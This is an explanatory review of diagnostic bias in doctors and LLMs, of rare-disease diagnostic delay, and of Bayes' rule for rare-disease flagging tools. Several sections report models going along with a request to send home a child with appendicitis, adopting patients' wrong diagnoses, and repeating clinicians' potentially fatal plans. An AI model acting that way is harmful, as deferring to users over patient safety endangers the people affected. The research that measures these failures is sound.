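Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) tested most directly whether better knowledge of diseases protects doctors from bias, in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*. They randomly assigned 91 junior doctors in Brazil to practise on diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. In a two-hour exercise, the doctors wrote down which findings would distinguish the possible diseases in each practice case, then compared their answers with those of experts. A week later, each doctor read a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, then diagnosed new cases, some of which resembled it.

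On those lookalike cases, doctors who had practised on the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, and those who had practised on the other group scored 0.24. The two groups did about equally well on the remaining cases, so the practice protected doctors only against confusing the diseases they had studied. Even the protected doctors made many errors on the lookalike cases, which were deliberately difficult. Nobody has shown that the benefit lasts longer than a week or helps doctors diagnose real patients.

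Another experiment more closely resembles getting a second opinion from an AI. It compared a checklist of general questions, such as whether the doctor had considered the flaws of rule-of-thumb thinking, with a list of 25 diseases that could explain the case. Only the list of diseases significantly improved accuracy. This is encouraging for software that produces such lists, but doctors would still need to know when to consult it. In Staal and colleagues' study, doctors wanted to look something up in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, but the difference was not significant.

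### Paired vignettes for AI models

*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes an early test of LLMs for these biases by Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier. They wrote ten short patient stories (vignettes), each for a different bias, in two versions with the same clinical facts. One version was phrased to trigger the bias and the other was neutral. They asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to answer as 500 imaginary clinicians who differed in specialty, experience, gender and location.

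GPT-4 showed a strong bias in nine of the ten. It recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of its answers when the vignette gave the odds of surviving the operation, and in 12% when it gave the matching odds of dying. In earlier studies, the gap among doctors shown a similar choice was 34 percentage points, about half as large. The order of the facts also mattered. GPT-4 listed a lung clot as a possible diagnosis every time the vignette opened with the patient coughing up blood, but 26% of the time when it opened with the patient's history of chronic lung disease. Ly found a similar pattern in emergency departments.

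GPT-4 also judged a past treatment inappropriate in 85% of answers when the patient had done badly and in none when the patient had done well. This hindsight bias makes LLMs risky graders of diagnostic errors, because a grader that knows how a case ended may mark the same list of diagnoses differently depending on the outcome.

The exception was base-rate neglect, or ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a test result. GPT-4 got the probability right about 94% of the time, whether the disease was common or rare, whereas doctors often get such questions badly wrong.

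The 500 imaginary clinicians make the sample look larger than it is, because every answer came from the same model and the persona's details made little difference. Gemini 1.0 Pro had different biases. It showed no framing effect in the surgery vignette, and it was less likely to order a test when the patient asked for one, whereas doctors tend to be more likely to. Both models are now several generations old, so these figures are out of date. The design is still useful because the two versions of each vignette differ only in wording.

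Later work has used a much larger set of cases, BiasMedQA, which adds cues for seven biases to 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* (2025) used it to compare two models with versions of themselves that reason step by step before answering. The reasoning versions were more accurate overall but not consistently less biased, and in Llama 3.3, reasoning made several of the biases worse. A general instruction to avoid bias helped a little. Sample cases that showed biased answers helped far more, just as specific examples had worked better than a general warning with doctors. But the sample cases also showed the model what kind of trick to expect, a hint it would not have with real patients.

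Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, gave eight models the BiasMedQA cases and converted each model's loss of accuracy into a score from 0 to 1, where higher means less bias. The only reasoning model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored highest, at 0.76. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and DeepSeek V3 only 0.08. But a very small Llama model scored 0.61, the same as Claude 4. A score based on lost accuracy can make a weak model look less biased than it is, because the model has fewer right answers to lose.

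### Answering without enough information

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. They took 250 questions from a medical exam set, removed the correct option from each and told the models they could decline to answer. The models still chose a wrong option in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. With a prompt that encouraged caution, the average fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved the most, but it also answered fewer questions correctly when the right option was available.

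An exam question with no correct option is unusual, and a doctor might also pick the least bad answer, but the study had no doctors for comparison. Its open-ended questions are closer to ordinary use. On these, the models reacted much better to obvious danger than to missing information. When a question lacked important details but contained no warning signs, they answered anyway 73% to 96% of the time. When details were missing but the situation sounded urgent, they did so only 5% to 36% of the time.

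In one of the researchers' examples of premature closure, a patient described recurring hand tremors in two sentences that gave few details. Grok 3 replied with a detailed differential diagnosis and some interim advice, then recommended seeing a doctor. The researchers presented this reply as a failure and preferred one that put seeing a doctor first. But premature closure means settling on a single diagnosis too soon, and a list of possible causes is nearly the opposite. The problem with the reply is that a long list based on two sentences looks better founded than it is.

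Other failures were much clearer. One request described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan, with or without the cautious prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Doctors wrote this question as one of 191 meant to provoke unsafe answers, so the result is weak evidence of how often users would get them.

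### Patients and doctors who suggest a diagnosis

Many people consult a chatbot with an explanation already in mind. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) tested six LLMs, including GPT-4o mini, as doctors for patients played by GPT-4o mini. Each simulated patient was given the facts of an exam case. In one condition, the patient described them neutrally. In the other, the patient believed in a plausible wrong diagnosis, emphasised whatever supported it and never gave it up. After three rounds of conversation, the model under test chose from four answers.

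The patient's belief lowered accuracy in all six models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 7 to 9 percentage points, and GPT-3.5 lost 39. Each question had three wrong options, so about a third of the errors would have matched the patient's belief if they had been random. Zuo and colleagues found that 47% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors and 81% of GPT-3.5's matched it, so the errors were biased towards what the patient believed.

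Prompts that warned the models about bias helped little. Handing the finished conversation to a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, for the final answer raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 39 points for most of the models, though some of that gain may reflect o1-mini's greater ability. All these models are old. Few real patients are as stubborn as the simulated ones, but real patients leave out facts, which the simulation was designed to prevent.

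Doctors can steer a model too. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models, most of them much newer, on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first produced its own list of diagnoses. It then saw the same case with a list of diagnoses and next steps from a doctor, and the researchers told it to do its own analysis. The doctor's list sometimes included the right diagnosis and sometimes didn't.

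When the doctor's list included the right diagnosis, the models' lists included it 20.4 percentage points more often than when the models worked alone. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gain is copying, which gives doctors nothing new. A second opinion is most useful when the doctor has missed the right diagnosis, but in those cases the models included it 5.4 points less often, on average, than alone. The loss was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss for GPT-5 but made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

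The models also repeated the doctor's bad ideas about what to do next, including an average of 32% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs cut this share to about 5%.

An easier remedy was to state in the prompt that the doctor was unsure. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash then regained the accuracy they had lost to wrong suggestions and kept the benefit of right ones. Doctors who are confident in a wrong diagnosis would not express doubt, but software could add the statement automatically, or ask the model for its list before showing it the doctor's diagnosis. Either would make the model's second opinion more independent of the doctor's.

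### From biased answers to harm

In a 2026 editorial in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, Adam Rodman and Laura Zwaan object to much of this research. They argue that a vignette designed to trigger a predictable error in a person or a model shows that the error can happen, but not how often it happens in a clinic, where information is sparse and colleagues consult each other, or how often it hurts anyone. They also point out that doctors benefit from colleagues' second opinions even though they know colleagues make mistakes. They think researchers should ask whether doctors diagnose better with a model than without it, rather than whether the model has a particular bias.

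Rodman and Zwaan add that a doctor and a model with different biases can complement each other. A model might give proper weight to how common a disease is, while the doctor knows which diseases are circulating locally. If their lists of diagnoses differ, the disagreement may prompt the doctor to reconsider. This is plausible, since GPT-4 was much better than doctors at using base rates but worse at resisting the effect of how a surgical risk was framed.

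The objection about frequency is sound. Ly and colleagues did study real visits, and found a large effect on testing but a very small one on when doctors found clots. AI models' scores are even less useful for estimating harm. A hospital can't use a 5.4-point drop on 61 exceptionally hard cases to estimate how many of its patients would receive a wrong diagnosis.

Tests of the model alone are still useful, though, even when the doctor and the model are also tested together. Two people are more useful than one because they make different mistakes, and Lopez and colleagues showed that a model can lose this advantage as soon as it reads the doctor's opinion. A trial that only gave some doctors a chatbot might find no benefit without revealing that the doctors had typed in their own diagnosis first. Researchers who know about the effect can assign some doctors to enter only the findings and others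 to enter their suspected diagnosis as well. Later sections describe trials of whether doctors accept wrong AI output too readily (automation bias) and an audit that tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health for anchoring.

The experiments also show that a model's accuracy on neatly written cases overstates its accuracy for a user who has already settled on a diagnosis. The drop varies so much between models that a hospital would need to measure it for the version it plans to use. The hospital should also count unnecessary tests, since these vignette scores leave out false alarms.

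## Surveys of how long rare diseases take to diagnose

An experiment on how doctors reason about a written case can't show what happens to patients who go from doctor to doctor for years, as many people with rare diseases do. In Europe, a disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than 5 in 10,000 people. More than 6,000 such diseases exist, most of them genetic, and no doctor can know them all, so software that lists possible diagnoses might help. Papers about such software often begin with the average time to diagnosis, but that average doesn't measure how much of the wait a better list would remove.

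### The Rare Barometer survey

The best-known European figure is an average of 4.7 years from first symptoms to confirmed diagnosis, reported in EURORDIS's *The diagnostic odyssey of people living with a rare disease* (2024). EURORDIS, an alliance of more than 1,000 rare disease organisations, collected the data through its survey programme, Rare Barometer. From March to June 2022, Rare Barometer ran an online questionnaire for patients and their close relatives, recruiting them through its own volunteer panel, patient organisations and social media. The survey had 10,453 respondents in 42 European countries, covering 1,675 diseases.

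Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, calculated that average from only the 6,507 respondents who had a confirmed diagnosis and gave dates for both events. The median was about nine months, but a quarter of these patients waited five years or more, which pulled up the average. A typical patient in the survey therefore waited much less than the half a decade that EURORDIS's *Major survey reveals lengthy diagnostic delays for rare disease patients* (2024) reports for the average patient.

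The average and the median also differ widely within groups.

| Group | Average wait (years) | Median wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Men | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| First symptoms before age 2 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| Age 2–9 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| Age 10–19 | 10.4 | 5.3 |
| Age 20–29 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Age 30–49 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Age 50 or over | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Referred to a centre of expertise | 4.3 | 0.7 |
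| Not referred | 5.4 | 1.0 |

Women waited longer than men even after Faye and colleagues adjusted for other factors, and most of the gap arose after the first medical visit. For teenagers, the researchers point to embarrassment and to adults who play down young people's symptoms. Part of the age pattern probably also arises because a person who fell ill at 15 can wait 40 years for a diagnosis and still answer a survey, but few people who fall ill at 60 can.

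A centre of expertise is a hospital unit that specialises in a rare disease or a group of them. Patients referred to one were diagnosed about a year sooner on average, but referral may not have caused the whole difference. Doctors tend to refer patients once they suspect something unusual, so the referred patients may already have been closer to a diagnosis.

A quarter of all respondents had eight or more consultations before their diagnosis. Doctors had diagnosed 60% with the wrong physical disease, and 60% had received a psychological diagnosis or felt that nobody took their symptoms seriously. In the smaller group that Faye and colleagues analysed, 73% reported at least one of these experiences, which the researchers call misdiagnosis. This broad definition includes cases where a doctor dismissed the symptoms without naming any disease.

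Misdiagnosed patients waited an average of 5.6 years for the right diagnosis, compared with 2.2 years for other patients, though a longer search also gives doctors more chances to be wrong. Among misdiagnosed patients, 68% said the error had delayed the right care and 52% said it had led to inappropriate care. Even among patients correctly diagnosed within a year, 62% had first been misdiagnosed or dismissed.

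### Where the time goes

The first stage, from first symptoms to first medical visit, took about five months on average, roughly a tenth of the total. The other 4.3 years came after that visit. EURORDIS also reports when three steps during that time took place: the first treatment of symptoms, an initial diagnosis and referral to a centre of expertise. Among patients who reached each step, it came an average of 3.5 to 3.8 years after the first symptoms.

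The survey didn't record when a doctor first suspected the right kind of disease. A list of possible diagnoses is meant to prompt that suspicion sooner. Medical records can sometimes supply the date. In *Drivers of Diagnostic Delay in Mitochondrial Disease*, Tinker, Jacob and colleagues (2026) studied 61 patients at a New York clinic for mitochondrial disease, a group of genetic disorders that impair the way cells produce energy. They dated suspicion from the first note, referral or test order that showed a doctor was considering a genetic cause. About 90% of the delay came before that point. Once a doctor suspected a genetic disease, confirmation took 1.3 years on average.

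In a study of patients with mitochondrial disease, 41% had seizures recorded in their notes, on average 1.8 years before diagnosis, and 27% had a stroke recorded, on average four years before. This is the best evidence that prompting doctors to consider the disease could help, because the information was there and nobody connected it. But because every patient had the disease, the study doesn't show how many other people with seizures or strokes a program would flag by mistake. It also covers only one specialist clinic, where more than a third of the patients had the same genetic variant.

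Waiting for a referral or a specialist's appointment may also delay diagnosis. Benito-Lozano, Arias-Merino and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic Process in Rare Diseases*, compared 699 Spanish patients whose diagnosis took more than a year from the first visit with 517 who had one sooner. They estimated the share of delays that would disappear if nobody waited more than six months at a given step, assuming that the wait caused the delay. The share was 30.2% for the step from first visit to referral, 21.4% for the step from referral to the specialist's appointment, and 12.6% for the time patients took to seek care.

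A better list of diagnoses could plausibly shorten the first of these steps. A family doctor who sees a rare disease on the list may refer the patient sooner, and to the right specialist. The list might also persuade a patient to see a doctor. But the Spanish data don't separate patients whose doctor suspected nothing from those whose doctor had too little time or couldn't arrange a referral. A list can do little to shorten the wait for the appointment, and could lengthen it if wrong suggestions send more people to the same few clinics.

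The last stage is the confirming test, which for many rare diseases is genetic. In the European survey, 23% of respondents said health professionals were reluctant to order a genetic test or didn't know enough to do so. These patients waited 7.7 years on average, compared with 3.9 for those who reported no such problem. A list that names a genetic disease might help overcome a doctor's reluctance, but only where the test is available.

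De Oliveira, Broch and colleagues (2026) report in *Rare diseases in Brazil* that the country's public health system offers exome sequencing, which reads the protein-coding parts of genes, only to people with intellectual disability. Seven of Brazil's 376 medical geneticists work in the North. Patients diagnosed by a DNA test had waited 7.2 years on average, compared with 4.0 years for those diagnosed by a biochemical test. Patients referred from primary care waited 6.8 years, compared with 2.8 for those referred during a hospital stay, probably because the hospital patients were more severely ill.

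### People without a diagnosis

A survey can calculate the time to diagnosis only for people who have been diagnosed. Among the Brazilian patients studied by de Oliveira and colleagues, those with a diagnosis had a median age at diagnosis of 8.7 years. When the researchers included 6,575 people who were still undiagnosed, the estimated median rose to 23.6 years. They used Kaplan–Meier analysis, which counts each person as undiagnosed up to the last date on record. The higher figure is also uncertain, because some of the undiagnosed people may not have a rare disease.

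The same gap may explain an odd result in the European survey. Patients in eastern, central and southern Europe reported shorter waits (3.1 years on average) than those in western (4.8) or northern Europe (5.4). Faye and colleagues suggest that in countries with less money for health care, patients may get a diagnosis quickly or never. A country's average wait can therefore be shorter because its hardest cases are never diagnosed.

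### Recruitment and memory

Patient organisations reach some patients much more easily than others. In the European survey, people with a relative who already had the same disease seemed to wait longer than people without one, contrary to what one would expect. A quarter of those with an affected relative had one disease, hereditary haemorrhagic telangiectasia, which affects the blood vessels. The difference disappeared when the researchers excluded that disease and one other that was common in this group.

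How participants are recruited can also affect the reported wait. *A decade to wait*, a New Zealand study of endometriosis, which is not a rare disease, cites research in which women recruited through a patient organisation reported longer delays than women recruited through hospitals. Small samples can also distort averages. The Australian part of Rare Barometer had 92 participants, and EURORDIS gives an average wait of 23.6 years for those who fell ill between the ages of 2 and 9, compared with 8.8 years for the same ages in Europe. A few very long waits could account for the difference.

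Patients recall the date of a diagnosis much more reliably than the date of their first symptom. *Concordance of self-reported and medical chart information on cancer diagnosis and treatment* compared breast cancer patients' answers with their charts and found that the month and year of diagnosis matched for 93.5%. By contrast, few people notice the month in which they began to tire easily, and after a diagnosis, patients may reinterpret older complaints as the start of the disease.

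Medical records avoid some of these problems but have their own gaps. According to *Do diagnostic delays in cancer matter?*, doctors are more likely to write down a pain that seems important. Symptoms they dismissed may be missing from the notes, even though studies of missed diagnoses need that information.

### Checks against medical records

The closest check on the surveys comes from Spain's national registry of rare disease patients, whose staff confirm each diagnosis from clinical reports. Benito-Lozano, López-Villalba and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases*, found an average wait of 6.2 years and a median of 2 years among 3,304 patients. Diagnosis took more than a year for 56.4% of them. An earlier survey by the Spanish patients' federation put that share at 49.7%, and the two sources reported similar shares of people waiting more than ten years (20.9% and 18.7%).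 The survey's figures were therefore not inflated relative to the registry's. However, both sources relied partly on volunteers, and a clinical report may repeat what the patient told the doctor about the first symptoms.

*Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* reports an average delay of 3.4 years among 7,909 patients in a southern Italian registry, with 46% waiting more than a year. The Brazilian study, which combined records with interviews, found an average of 6.2 years and a median of 2.9. These studies support the claim that long waits are common, but the mix of diseases and the way of counting vary too much to support one exact figure for all rare diseases.

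Estimates of diagnostic delay vary even for a single disease. Tinker, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic delay in monogenic disease*, reviewed 259 studies of diseases caused by a single gene and found 12 definitions of diagnostic delay. For hereditary angioedema, which causes attacks of swelling, the reported delay ranged from 0.7 to 22.7 years. Across all the diseases, the delay was 7.1 years in studies that reported averages and 3.0 years in studies that reported medians.

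### Evidence that a tool shortens the wait

Only five of those 259 studies tested a way of shortening the delay. Two found an improvement, and one of these involved a computer algorithm. Other researchers have estimated what software might have achieved for past patients, which is easier than testing it on new ones.

*Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?* (Ronicke, Hirsch and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which researchers entered the records of 93 patients from a German clinic for rare inflammatory diseases into a program called Ada DX, visit by visit. In 53.8% of cases, the program listed the right disease among its first five suggestions more than a month before doctors diagnosed it. The median gain was three months. But the clinic's head had favoured patients whose diagnosis had taken a long time, and the developers added missing diseases and findings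 to the program during the study. The comparison also assumes that a doctor would have picked the right disease from the five and acted on it at once. Tests on written cases, covered in a later section, make similar assumptions.

Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding*, searched past British general practice records with 42 algorithms for 34 rare diseases. The British company Mendelian developed the algorithms to search records without waiting for a doctor's request. Among patients flagged before their diagnosis, the median time from flag to diagnosis ranged from 1 month to 170 months, depending on the disease. These figures leave out everyone the algorithms missed or flagged only after diagnosis. Half the algorithms flagged fewer than 4% of the people known to have the disease, and the one for Turner syndrome flagged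 most of its patients after their diagnosis.

According to *The CAPTURED trial*, researchers began recruiting British general practices in January 2026 for a trial of this kind of software that will run until 2031. They are testing algorithms for ten treatable conditions, together with support to help practices investigate the patients flagged. Veeva's *Channelling algorithm proficiency to understand recognise and elucidate disease* lists it as a stepped-wedge trial, in which practices start the programme at different times in random order and those still waiting serve as the comparison. The trial can show whether the whole package works, but it will have trouble separating the effect of the algorithms from that of the support.

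### What an evaluation should record

Comparing the average wait for a diagnosis before and after a hospital introduces a tool can make a useful tool look harmful. Suppose a clinic diagnoses five patients, each after one year. A new tool then helps it diagnose a sixth, who has been ill for 20 years. The average wait rises from one year to just over four. Something like this may have happened across Europe as genetic tests improved. In the Rare Barometer data, patients diagnosed before 2000 had waited 2.5 years on average, and those diagnosed from 2015 to 2019 had waited 5.5 years.

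Grouping patients by the year they fell ill creates the opposite error. In the Spanish registry, the share of patients with a delay of more than a year appeared to fall by 55% a year from 2018 to 2021. But the researchers counted only patients registered by 1 January 2022, so anyone who fell ill in 2021 and already had a diagnosis could not have waited more than a year. A diagnostic tool introduced in 2018 would have appeared to reduce long delays sharply even if it had no effect.

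A comparison group avoids both errors if researchers measure time from the same point for everyone, such as the first visit after the study begins, and keep following patients who remain undiagnosed. They can then report the share of each group with a confirmed diagnosis after one year, two years and so on. Changes in genetic testing or in doctors' awareness would affect both groups, so a difference between them would be better evidence that the tool helped.

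The main outcome should be the time to confirmed diagnosis, but researchers should also report the dates of the first recorded symptom, first suspicion, referral and test. If suspicion comes two years earlier but confirmation doesn't, the delay is in the clinics or laboratories. Researchers should also count wrong diagnoses and the treatments that followed, since many patients with a quick diagnosis had a wrong one first. They should count false alarms both with and without the AI tool, because some of the people it sends for needless genetic tests would have had them anyway.

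## Calculations of how often a suggested rare disease is right

A tool that looks for rare diseases will raise false alarms. Before any patient uses it, an evaluator can estimate their number from the base rate of the disease among the people assessed and the tool's sensitivity and specificity.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines these numbers into the probability that a flagged person has the disease. In words, that probability is the number of ill people the tool flags divided by the number of all the people it flags. As a formula:

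probability of disease after a flag = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The last term in the square brackets represents the false alarms. The result is the positive predictive value for whatever group the base rate describes. Doctors usually call the base rate the pre-test probability and the result the post-test probability.

A shorter version of the calculation uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 20% means odds of 1:4. After a positive result, a doctor multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). This is how many times more often a positive result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. The pneumonia tool in the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, has a likelihood ratio of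 4.5. At a base rate of 20%, a positive result raises the odds from 1:4 to 4.5:4, a probability of 53%, as before.

The pre-test probability, sensitivity and specificity should all describe the same kind of patient. *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (2025) points out that the usual formula accounts only for the test result, whereas doctors also know the patient's age, symptoms and history. If these change the pre-test probability, they may change the sensitivity and specificity too. With AI tools, there is also a risk of counting the same evidence twice. A doctor might raise the pre-test probability of a disease because of a patient's rash, then raise it again because the software flagged the disease based on the same rash.

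### A disease that affects 10 people in 100,000

Suppose 10 of 100,000 patients have a disease. A tool with 90% sensitivity finds 9 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 99,990 patients, or about 1,000.

| | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool with 99% specificity | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Tool with 99.9% specificity | 9 | 100 | 8% |
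| First tool, then an independent test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity | 8 | 10 | 45% |

Raising the first tool's sensitivity so that it found all ten patients would increase the share of correct flags only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Better specificity helps a lot, because almost everyone assessed does not have the disease, and even a tiny error rate among them produces many false alarms.

A flag that is right less than 1% of the time is still informative, because it raises the probability of disease from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. That might justify looking at an old blood result or asking about family history, but it would not justify treatment.

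The second test works so well because it starts from this higher probability. It also misses one in ten of the remaining patients with the disease, so the two tests together find about eight of the original ten. The gain depends on the tests making unrelated mistakes. A genetic test probably would, since it measures something different from the symptoms that triggered the flag. A second AI model that reads the same notes might not, because a misleading phrase that caused the first model's mistake could cause the same mistake in the second. If the second model repeated half of the first one's 1,000 false alarms, only 1.6% of the people flagged by both would have the disease, even if the second model had 99% specificity among patients in general.

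### Thousands of rare diseases at once

Rare diseases are common when counted together. Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, added up figures from Orphanet, a European database that then listed 6,172 rare diseases. They estimated that 3.5% to 5.9% of people, or 263 to 446 million worldwide, have one at any given time. The true share is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out rare cancers and infections and covers about two-thirds of the other diseases. An older figure of 6% to 8% is still widely used, but the researchers traced it to American publications from around 1990 that gave no analysis to support it.

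Of the 3,585 rare diseases that Nguengang Wakap and colleagues analysed, 390 account for more than 98% of the people affected, while 84.5% affect fewer than one person in a million. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* reports almost the same pattern, but it uses the same database, so it isn't an independent check.

By these figures, a family doctor with 2,000 patients can expect 70 to 118 of them to have some rare disease, although specialists will already have diagnosed many. If a disease affects one person in a million, 500 such doctors would have about one patient with it between them. A tool is therefore much more likely to be right when it suggests that a patient may have a rare disease than when it names a particular one. Suppose 2% of patients have an undiagnosed rare disease and a tool detects them as a group with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.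 About 65% of its flags would be right. No tool is likely to do that well, because rare diseases have so little in common, but the calculation shows why a general prompt to refer the patient can be useful even when the tool can't identify the disease.

Naming the disease is much harder. If a tool checked each patient for 6,000 diseases with 99.9% specificity for each, it would wrongly flag an average of six diseases per person. To limit wrong flags to one for every 100 people, it would need a specificity of about 99.9998% for each disease. Nobody could confirm that specificity for most of the diseases, because even a study of a million people would produce only one or two false flags for each on average.

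### What a place on a list means

Software that produces a differential diagnosis names only the few conditions that seem to fit best, to avoid overwhelming the doctor. Being on the list is therefore not equivalent to a positive test. A program that always lists ten conditions will do so even when the evidence for most of them is poor, so listing a disease tenth is not a recommendation to test for it.

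The number of false alarms therefore depends on what the doctor does with the list. Suppose a program lists the disease from the earlier example for 9 people who have it and 1,000 who don't. If doctors order a genetic test for 7 of the 9 and for 2% of the 1,000, they test 27 people, of whom 7 have the disease. Reading each of the other 980 wrong entries takes a few seconds. The doctor's judgement acts as a second test. Like a second AI model, it adds most when the doctor has new information, such as from an examination or a question about relatives, and least when the doctor only rereads the notes that the software used. A patient who reads the list at home has less to check it against.

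The order of a list can also be misleading. A doctor may put a blood clot in the lung first because it is by far the most likely explanation, or because missing it could be fatal, even if its probability is only 2%. A reader can't tell which reason applies unless the list includes probabilities or an explanation of its order.

### Test sets and ordinary clinics

Researchers need enough patients with rare diseases to measure whether a tool finds them, so they often build test sets in which such patients are common. *RareAlert* (2026), which describes a rare-disease screening tool, used 750 cases in a pilot study of its prompts, including 250 cases of rare disease. This is a reasonable way to compare prompts, but if a tool had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 82% of its flags would be correct on such a set, compared with only 8% where 1% of patients had a rare disease.

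Choosing the cut-off, the risk score above which a tool raises a flag, can involve the same mistake. The RareAlert researchers used the Youden index, which picks the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, and so counts a percentage point of each equally. In the example of 100,000 patients, one more point of specificity prevents about 1,000 false alarms, while one more point of sensitivity finds an average of 0.1 more patients with the disease. The cut-off this index picks could therefore be a very poor choice for a clinic.

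A tool's stated probabilities also don't apply to populations where the disease is more or less common than in the test set. Suppose a tool is well calibrated on a test set where half the patients have the disease, and it gives a patient a 90% probability. The patient's findings have raised the odds of disease from 1:1 to 9:1. For a patient with the same findings from a population where 1% have the disease, the correct probability is about 8%.

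An evaluator therefore needs to know which conditions occur in the place where people will use the tool, and how common each one is. Gallstones and alcohol cause most pancreatitis worldwide, but in some regions where intestinal roundworms are common, the worms cause nearly a quarter of cases. A model trained on American records could easily leave out the worms as a cause. Local records would help, but they contain only the diagnoses that doctors made. A condition that local doctors usually miss will look rarer than it is, and a model trained on their records may miss it too.

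Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, showed that an LLM's diagnostic accuracy depends on the setting described in the prompt. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology* and asked for three possible diagnoses for each. With no information about the setting, the model included the right diagnosis in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when the prompt explained that these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases were more likely, and fell to 59.9% when the prompt described a primary care clinic. In one case, a woman with a contraceptive coil had a pelvic abscess caused by actinomycosis, an unusual bacterial infection. The model named actinomycosis only when given the quiz prompt, and otherwise suggested more common causes.

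Fukushima and colleagues compare the misleading primary care prompt to an attack that feeds a model false data. But the model may have done roughly what a good family doctor would do, favouring common diseases because the prompt implied that they were more likely. If so, a tool that scores highest on a quiz might name too many rare diseases in a clinic. The study can't show whether this happens, since it included no ordinary patients. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, and the model may have seen the published cases in training.

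How often a flag is right changes with the base rate, even if the tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Those two figures can also change if the patients tested have more or less clear-cut cases than those seen in practice, which is called a spectrum effect. Researchers who test a tool on patients with advanced, typical disease will overestimate how well it finds early cases. If they compare those patients with healthy volunteers, they will also overestimate its specificity, because a clinic's other patients often have illnesses that resemble the disease.

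Real hospital notes are usually less clear-cut than textbook cases. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) describes a test of open-source LLMs on findings from the notes of 223 patients whose records mentioned a rare disease. The models missed about 60% of the diseases, a much worse result than earlier studies had reported. Most of the patients had at least one finding typical of their disease, so the researchers argue that the models ranked it too low. But one typical finding is weak evidence, and if it also fits several common illnesses, Bayes' rule would often put the rare disease below them. The researchers may be right about some cases, but in others the low rank may be correct.

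Other tests also show that LLMs diagnose rare diseases less accurately than common ones. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), a baseline system in simulated consultations diagnosed 56.3% of common diseases and 37.1% of rare ones. A team of cooperating AI agents raised these figures to 61.1% and 49.0%. The 90% sensitivity assumed in the worked example is therefore a high estimate.

One possible cause is that LLMs learn how common a disease is from how often people write about it. To avoid relying on this, the system in *MoBayes* (2026) uses an LLM for the conversation and a separate program for the probabilities. Its accuracy was nearly the same for common and rare diseases, whereas GPT-5.4 alone did much worse on the rare ones. However, the test covered only 49 diseases, and "rare" meant the least common third of them. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested much rarer diseases. Small language models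 named an ultra-rare disease first in 0.7% to 4.6% of cases, compared with about 24% for a program that searches for matching records. Among diseases that appear about equally often in text, results were still about 17 percentage points better for the less rare ones, so how often a disease is written about doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. The paper doesn't attribute the rest to rarity itself.

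### How doctors estimate probabilities

Doctors could in principle correct for base rates when they read a tool's suggestions. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of how well 553 American primary care practitioners, about half of them doctors in training, estimate probabilities. One question concerned a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Out of 1,000 people, the test flags the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so a positive result is right about 2% of the time, but the median answer was 95%.

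*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that people, including doctors, often give a test's sensitivity when asked for its positive predictive value. They make this mistake with breast screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, about 7% of women with a positive mammogram have cancer.

Morgan and colleagues also described four patients to practitioners and asked them to estimate the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel set the correct ranges from published research. The practitioners' median estimates were too high at every step. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports the same tendency among 414 doctors in Istanbul, in all six of its scenarios.

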